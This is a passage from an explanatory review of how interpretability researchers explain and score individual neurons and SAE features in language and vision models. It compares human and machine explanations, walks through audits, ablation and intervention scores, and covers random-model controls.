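Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, had a faithfulness close to 1. It was about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes all the neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations, and this alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a less accurate method for estimating how much each unit matters.

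In another experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions in Choi and colleagues' database. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

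These results show that neurons can be good units for tracing a behaviour, but not that they are easy to explain. A neuron with five unrelated triggers could play a clear role in each of five small circuits, even if any short description of it scored poorly across all text. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, so the other 234 may be much harder to understand. Even among the 23, a description doesn't always reveal the neuron's role. One of the neurons that help produce "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues list better automatic descriptions as something their approach still needs.

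A compromise is to keep the neuron but divide it into parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this with ROTATE, which uses only the model's weights and doesn't run the model at all. It compares a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary, which gives a score $x$ for every token, and measures the kurtosis of these scores:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of }(x-\bar x)^4}{\left(\text{average of }(x-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

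Kurtosis is about 3 for scores that follow a bell curve, and about 10,000 if ten tokens out of 100,000 score 1 and the rest score 0. Avrahamy and colleagues observed that neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, so ROTATE rotates a neuron's weights to find directions where kurtosis is as high as possible. They call these directions vocabulary channels, and each should stand for one of the neuron's concepts.

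Unlike OpenAI's search, ROTATE does not use explanation scores, so simulation scores could independently test its channels. The scores might still be low for channels that behave like output features.

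## Do machines explain neurons as well as people do?

A low score may mean that the explainer gave a poor explanation, or that no short explanation of the neuron would score well. Having people explain the same neurons can help tell these apart. If their explanations score much higher, the explainer is the problem and a better one should help.

People's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's in OpenAI's 2023 experiments, and OpenAI took this as a sign of room for improvement. The researchers wrote some early explanations themselves, then used paid contractors for the human baseline. But the contractors' explanations also scored poorly in absolute terms, so an explainer that matched them would still have left most GPT-2 XL neurons badly explained.

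Later comparisons found smaller differences, and one put the machine ahead:

| Study | People | Machine | What they explained | Judge | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Paid contractors | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL neurons | GPT-4 as simulator | People |
| EleutherAI | One author | Llama 3 70B and others | GPT-2 SAE features (35 by the author, 350 by the models) | Detection and fuzzing | About equal |
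| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | Human explanations of 100 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models | SAE features | Detection, fuzzing and simulation | People on simulation, otherwise about equal |
| Choi and colleagues | One author, the best of four annotators | Trained GPT-4o-mini | 100 Llama-3.1-8B neurons | Two Llama simulators | Machine |

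EleutherAI's 35 features are too few to show that people and models are equally good. If detection scores have a standard deviation of about 0.16 across features, roughly the spread in the later paper, the difference between an average over 35 features and one over 350 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. A sample this size could easily miss a gap of 0.04, the difference between Llama 8B's and Llama 70B's median detection scores in that paper. EleutherAI also notes that people weren't always trying to get high fuzzing and detection scores, and that the explanations people find good may need different metrics.

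In the later paper, people scored higher than Claude on simulation (0.36 compared with 0.30), but it's hard to say how reliable that lead is. The paper reports that the middle half of the scores ran from 0.32 to 0.39 for people and from 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude, which would make the lead very consistent. These ranges look too narrow to be the spread across features, though, because the paper also describes features that scored 0.04 and 0.73. If the ranges show the uncertainty of the median instead, the lead is only about one standard error and could be chance.

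### The comparison that the machine won

Choi and colleagues first had four experts explain several neurons, then chose the expert whose scores were consistently higher to explain 100 random neurons from across Llama's layers. For each neuron, this annotator explained either the positive or the negative activations, using the same exemplars as the machine but without seeing its explanations. The annotator could also run the simulator on a draft, look at the score and revise. The annotator wrote an average of 3.01 drafts per neuron and took six hours in total, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron.

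The machine wrote 25 explanations per neuron. Choi and colleagues took the highest-scoring explanation from each side and scored both on new excerpts:

| Simulator | Machine | Human | Neurons on which the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences are statistically significant, with p-values of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.02. However, these p-values only indicate whether the result would hold for other neurons, not for other people, because the comparison includes only one person. That person was the best of four, which makes the machine's lead more impressive, but was also an author of the method being tested.

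The machine also had about eight times as many attempts. Suppose the person and the machine wrote equally good drafts on average, and let $\sigma$ be the part of the spread between drafts that carries over to new text. If the drafts are independent and normally distributed, the best of 25 beats the best of three by

$$(1.97-0.85)\,\sigma = 1.12\,\sigma$$

A $\sigma$ of 0.054 would produce the whole 0.06 lead, and that is small compared with how widely the scores of the machine's drafts for neuron L31/N8883 varied. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the machine, because its drafts are separate attempts, while a person who revises in response to a score should improve with each draft. Repeating the comparison with only the best of three machine explanations would be a simple check.

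A more basic problem is that a machine scored the explanations. The trained simulator was trained on explanations by a similar explainer, so it may have handled the machine's wording better than people's. The prompted simulator had no such training, and machine explanations still scored 12% higher than human ones, compared with 11% higher under the trained simulator. Familiar wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead.

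Even so, a small difference in score may mean little to a reader. For one neuron, the machine's explanation, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" followed by three examples, scored 0.83. The annotator's explanation also named terms related to reinforcement learning, but gave seven examples, such as "policy" and "converge", and scored 0.74. Most people would consider the two equivalent, yet the gap between their scores is larger than the average gap between machine and human scores.

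The result is therefore good evidence that a trained explainer with 25 attempts can match one skilled person working quickly, but weak evidence that machines understand neurons better than people do. Similarly, SASC's explanations of BERT outscored human ones on SASC's own measure, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions of artificial vision neurons to people's, as Atkinson and Feucht report.

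For labelling a whole model, roughly matching a person is enough, because labelling every neuron by hand would take far too long.

### People and machines struggle with the same neurons

Choi and colleagues also found that human and machine scores were correlated across the 100 neurons with both simulators, so the annotator tended to do poorly on the same neurons as the machine.

Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends on the neuron and test, which is the same for both explainers, and a part that depends on the particular explanation. If the second part varies equally for people and machines, and independently, the correlation between their scores is

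$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2+\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}$$

If the shared part had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other part 0.1 (invented figures), the correlation would be 0.8, and 80% of the variation in scores between neurons would not depend on who wrote the explanation.

The shared part can include the neuron's complexity, gaps in the exemplars given to both explainers, and the simulator's poor handling of certain kinds of explanation, whether a person or a machine writes them.

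The test excerpts also affect the scores, and a neuron's human and machine explanations were tested on the same ones. An unlucky draw of excerpts would lower both scores, while the credit for recognising active excerpts, which Chen measured in OpenAI's data, could raise both.

Choi and colleagues consider the correlation a good sign that the simulator and the annotator find the same neurons hard, but say it doesn't guarantee that the simulator's preferences match people's. Researchers could separate the effect of the neuron from that of the scoring by testing the human explanations with one simulator and set of excerpts, and the machine explanations with a different simulator and different excerpts. Any correlation that remained would be much better evidence that the difficulty lies in the neuron or its exemplars.

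The correlation is evidence against the idea that low scores come mainly from a weak explainer. If a weak explainer were the main cause, a skilled person should do well on many of the neurons that the machine fails on.

### People as judges of machine explanations

People can also take the simulator's place by reading an explanation and predicting the activations. In 2023 they did this better than OpenAI's simulators. Most human studies since then have also had people predict activations. No published study from 2026 seems to have had both people and a current frontier model explain the same neurons.

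In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of SAE features from a medical search system and rated, from 1 to 4, how likely each of 30 passages was to activate a given feature. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the real labels and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, with all three errors being missed activations.

These descriptions were clearly useful to people, but the test favoured them. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, half the passages showed the feature active, and averaging across five experts removes some individual mistakes. With only 30 passages, the correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.91.

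*C2R* (2026), a paper on a method for training SAEs, compared people with a machine judge more directly. Three people repeated the explaining and judging on 30 features from Gemma-2-2B, each making 450 predictions. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with GPT-5-mini's. The scores can differ despite this agreement because each feature's score is based on about 15 predictions, so one disagreement can change it noticeably. These results support using a machine judge for averages more than for ranking individual features.

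Large human tests are rare because they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that having three people label each of 50,000 images for a single explanation of a vision neuron would cost about $600. Human error is also a problem when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to something in one image in 1,000, and a rater gives the wrong label to 1% of images. For every 100,000 images, the rater will correctly label about 99 that contain the concept and wrongly label about 999 that don't. The correlation is then

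$$\sqrt{\frac{99}{99+999}\times\frac{99}{100}} \approx 0.30$$

even though the explanation is perfect. A low score from human judges can therefore be as misleading as one from a poor simulator.

### How far both are from a full account

Human and machine explanations are much closer in score to each other than to a full account of the neuron. Under Choi and colleagues' trained simulator, an explanation with the machine's average score accounts for 37% of the variation in activations, and one with the annotator's average score accounts for 30%. Under the prompted simulator, the figures are 14% and 12%. Simulator error causes some of the shortfall, but scoring mostly on top excerpts may overstate how well the explanations cover the neuron's weaker activity.

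Human labels can also be too general to distinguish one unit from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analysed 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand after seeing how each one activates. The experts used only 235 different labels, which averaged about three words. Of the 722 features, 129 had a unique label, while 101 shared the label "plural nouns".

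Several features can correctly share a label, because features in different layers may respond to the same thing. If all 101 features are active on every plural noun, the label is correct for each of them. But if each is active on only its own 1% of plural nouns, the label would score only about 0.1 on a large random sample. The real case is probably between these two, and we can't tell from the label alone which features it describes well.

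People in these experiments had only a few minutes with a set of exemplars, so the results don't show the most that people can find out about a neuron. OpenAI's team found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. Bills and colleagues credit one researcher with finding neurons for similes, among others, by comparing neurons with predictions based on single tokens. Gibson needed the model's weights to work out what neuron 704 in GPT-2 small responds to.

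## Is a high-scoring explanation a correct one?

A correct explanation should predict a neuron's activations on any text, not only on the ten or so excerpts in a scoring sample. Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to know how the neuron affects the output, which simulation scores don't measure.

### An audit of OpenAI's best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in both ways. To see how well the explanations predict activity, they drew 300 neurons at random from those with scores of at least 0.8. By their count, that group contains about 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6%, although OpenAI announced only a little over 1,000.

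They treated each explanation as a set of words and phrases. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". If the explanation is perfect, the neuron's activation is above zero on everything in the set and on nothing outside it.

GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The share that activated the neuron is the explanation's precision $P$. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the explanation. The share that did is the recall $R$. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed the incorrect or ambiguous ones. They then combined the two measures:

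$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 score 0.56, while randomly assigned explanations had an F1 score of 0. So even among OpenAI's best explanations, about a third of the words that fit an explanation didn't activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated it didn't fit.

One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". The neuron was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was also active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days that did not activate it did not follow "on". The explanation gives a typical trigger but leaves out much of the context that affects whether the neuron activates.

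Another explanation, "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", covers only the small side of a contrast between small and large. When Huang and colleagues replaced "negligible impact" with "drastic impact", and made similar swaps in other sentences, the neuron was about as active as before. They inspected 100 explanations with recall errors and found at least six that missed an opposite in this way. More often, the explanation missed an unrelated but coherent group of words that also activated the neuron, as would happen with a polysemantic neuron.

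An explanation with these errors can still score highly in simulation because, as in the "stop" example, the scoring sample contains so few excerpts that could reveal them. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts will reveal the mistake is only about 0.5%.

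An explanation can also reach the top group by luck, depending on which excerpts were drawn. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations of single weights. When the researchers redrew the test text, 85 to 90% of the spread in scores persisted in weight-sparse models, but barely half did in an ordinary model. The unstable part made the ordinary model's weights look easier to explain than they were.

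The audit is stricter than simulation scoring in two other ways, which may account for some of the low F1 scores. It counts any activation above zero. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on "2000" and 0.1 on hundreds of other words, an explanation that mentions only "2000" would have very low recall, even though it predicts nearly all the variation in the neuron's activations. The audit also gives rare words as much weight as common ones. So the F1 scores are good evidence that the explanations are incomplete, but they understate how well the explanations predict strong activations in ordinary text.

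Among the 300 neurons, F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with simulation scores. This suggests that a simulation score of 0.95 is little reason to trust an explanation more than one that scored 0.82. Simulation scores could still be useful over a wider range, since all 300 were between 0.8 and 1.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' effects by moving activations from one prompt to another. Suppose the model correctly completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". The researchers run it on "The capital of Italy is", record the activations of a group of neurons, and insert them while the model processes the sentence about Canada. If those neurons carry the information that the rest of the model uses to identify the country, the answer should change to "Rome".

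The researchers ran 12 such tasks, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27%, concern one of these concepts. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts that the model could complete correctly. In each layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently OpenAI's method linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer.

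On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as the same number of random neurons. They did better than random only for numbers. The researchers also chose neurons by measuring activations directly, looking for high values on the concept's words and low values elsewhere. These neurons did far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The layer therefore contained a smaller group of neurons that mattered, but choosing neurons by their explanations didn't find it.

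This result is stronger evidence about typical explanations than about the best ones. The 48 layers have 1,700 high-scoring neurons, or about 35 per layer on average, which is fewer than the 64 in each layer's top 1%. The direct method also had an advantage because it used words from the test prompts.

A correct explanation can fail this test too. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, swapping one of them may change nothing. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough. But Arora and colleagues often switched Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a question about a state's capital by changing one neuron, so whether a single neuron is enough may depend on the model and the task.

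### Is English precise enough?

Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary language is a good medium for explanations. One of OpenAI's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Here "related food items" could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. In conversation, people can clear up such ambiguities by asking each other what they meant, but someone reading 300,000 stored explanations has no one to ask.

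Explainers could write in a restricted form of English, but readers would have to learn its rules. Huang and colleagues argue that it may then be better to use a language that already has exact rules, such as a programming language. A program that marks the tokens on which a neuron should be active would need no simulator. Researchers could run it on millions of tokens and list every mistake.

Short programs would work well as explanations for neurons that respond to spellings, dates or fixed phrases. It is harder to see how a short program could recognise similes or informal French without calling a language model, which would make the explanation vague again. The structured descriptions in *Semantic Regexes* are a compromise. They were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English, but they still rely on categories such as "political title", and someone has to decide what those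 categories include.

The researchers removed ambiguous sentences from the audit, so vague wording isn't the main reason for the low F1 scores. A more precise language would make errors easier to find but wouldn't give the explainer more information about the neuron.

### Putting simulated activations back into the model

OpenAI's ablation score tests an explanation by its consequences for the model's output. Researchers run the subject model normally, then with the simulated activations in place of the neuron's real ones, and then with the neuron's average activation on every token. The score is

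$$1 - \frac{\text{average } D(\text{output with simulated activations},\ \text{normal output})}{\text{average } D(\text{output with mean activation},\ \text{normal output})}$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that preserves the output no better than the neuron's average scores 0. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that most of OpenAI's explanations scored very close to 0 on random excerpts.

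Oikarinen and Weng adapted the score to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by measuring the change in the model's prediction error instead of the divergence. They compared three existing methods with their own, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski. One version takes its concepts from the images' labels and the other from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives average scores for layer 4:

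| Method | Correlation | Ablation score | $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Weighted concepts, from labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The existing methods all averaged about 0.02 or less, and the best new one averaged only 0.073. We would expect scores this low from the correlations. After the best rescaling, predictions with correlation $r$ leave errors that are $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as those from always predicting the average. If the change in the model's prediction error is proportional to the error in the activation, the ablation score should be about $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is shown in the last column of the table. This estimate matches the scores of the two best methods almost exactly but is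 too low for the others, perhaps because a few neurons have correlations much higher than the average.

For small changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of the error, so OpenAI's ablation score should be close to $r^2$. The average correlation of 0.151 in GPT-2 XL would then give a score of about 0.02. The near-zero ablation scores therefore aren't strong separate evidence against the explanations, because they mostly reflect the same low correlations, squared.

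Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and prediction error on 50,000 images. The 15 most activating images, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of the total change. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. One neuron in layer 4 responds most strongly to snow and skiing but responds weakly to dogs and similar animals. An explanation that mentions only snow describes the top images accurately but omits the weaker response to animals.

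### A human test across the whole range

Many studies have shown people a neuron's most activating images and asked whether a description fits them. This measures only recall, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. For a neuron that responds only to dalmatians, the description "animals" would fit every image shown. People would notice the mistake only if they also saw cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive.

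The final version of that study, *Beyond Top Activations*, estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across a full set of 50,000 images. Because most concepts are rare, a small random sample may contain no examples at all. The researchers therefore showed people more of the images that affect the correlation most, choosing an image $x$ with probability roughly proportional to

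$$|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

where $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ is SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. They drew a fifth of the sample uniformly and gave over-sampled images less weight in the calculation, so that the choice of images wouldn't bias the result.

The raters were wrong about 23% of the time, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine their answers. Suppose 5% of images contain a concept, and two of three raters report seeing it in a given image. A majority vote would count the concept as present, but the probability that it is there is only about 15%. If all three report it, the probability rises to 66%.

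The study covered 100 random neurons in each of two image models and five explanation methods. Three raters judged each of 180 images for every neuron and explanation, at a total cost of $2,160. Without the two improvements, the same accuracy would have cost about $90,000. The table gives average correlations, first with SigLIP's estimates as the starting point for Bayes' rule and then with the same starting probability for every image:

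| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP | ResNet-50, without | ViT-B/16, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, limited here to one concept per neuron. It came first in every column, and the researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. But it uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, so the first two columns may favour it. Without SigLIP's estimates, its lead over CLIP-Dissect isn't statistically significant in either model.

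MAIA and DnD, which use language models to write detailed descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. People had preferred MAIA's descriptions of artificial neurons, but real neurons are active on a wider range of images. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that both methods describe the top images too specifically and that their descriptions vary more in quality. It also notes that such methods might do better on SAE features, and that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need expert knowledge.

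### Scoring the effect on the output

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes intervention scoring, which tests an explanation of how an SAE feature affects a model's output. The researchers amplify the feature and show the explainer which next tokens become more likely. If these are "4", "10" and "40", the explainer might answer "numbers". The subject model then writes up to eight tokens from each of 30 prompts with the feature amplified, and a language model judges how well the explanation fits the text. The researchers keep the size of the change in the subject model's predictions fixed because, with strong enough amplification, the model would write the same word after every prompt and almost any feature would become easy to describe.

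The fuzzing scores were for explanations written from exemplars, and the intervention scores were for explanations written from effects, so the slight negative correlation between them doesn't show whether an explanation that does well on fuzzing also predicts the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test is more direct. Exemplar-based descriptions of Gemma 2 2B features passed it only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

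### High scores in models that have learned nothing

An explanation that predicts activity well may still describe nothing that the model learned. Heap and colleagues found evidence that suggests this: fuzzing scores were often similar for SAE features from trained and random transformers. They randomised the weights in three ways, including one that kept the trained vectors for each token and one that used the models' actual weights from before training. The gap in scores was clearer in the smallest Pythia models and narrower in the largest.

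They also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell close to chance. This suggests that the high scores arise because a random transformer still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is then correct and its high score is justified, but the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned to do.

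Training the SAE seems to matter more for these scores than training the model does, since features from an SAE with random weights scored barely above chance even on a trained model. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare scores with those from a randomised model, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. For neurons, the same comparison would show how much of the score in GPT-2 XL's early layers comes from responses to single words that even an untrained network might have.

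### Uses for a partly wrong explanation

Huang and colleagues accept that OpenAI's explanations can help people explore hypotheses about a model, as long as users know the error rates. If someone searches the explanations for "Texas" and tests the 50 neurons that turn up, each wrong explanation wastes only one test. Similarly, Arora and colleagues picked out neurons partly by their descriptions, then confirmed most of the neuron groups' roles by changing the neurons' activations.

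*Beyond Top Activations* measured how well descriptions work for finding neurons that respond to a given class of image. For each class in a new set of images, the researchers chose the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name. They calculated the chance that this neuron was more active on an image from that class than on one from another class, which would be 50% for a neuron unrelated to the class. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, the average was 79% with Linear Explanations, 76% with CLIP-Dissect, 75% with INVERT and 70% with DnD. The descriptions were good enough to find useful neurons even though their correlations with the neurons' activations were only 0.1 to 0.2.

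An auditor who searches the explanations for "deception" and finds nothing can't conclude that the model has no neuron that responds to it. In Huang and colleagues' audit, half of the words that activated the neurons didn't fit the explanations, even though these were OpenAI's best. A neuron might respond to deception as one of several triggers, but have an explanation that mentions only another trigger. Auditors can still use the explanations to find candidates for testing.
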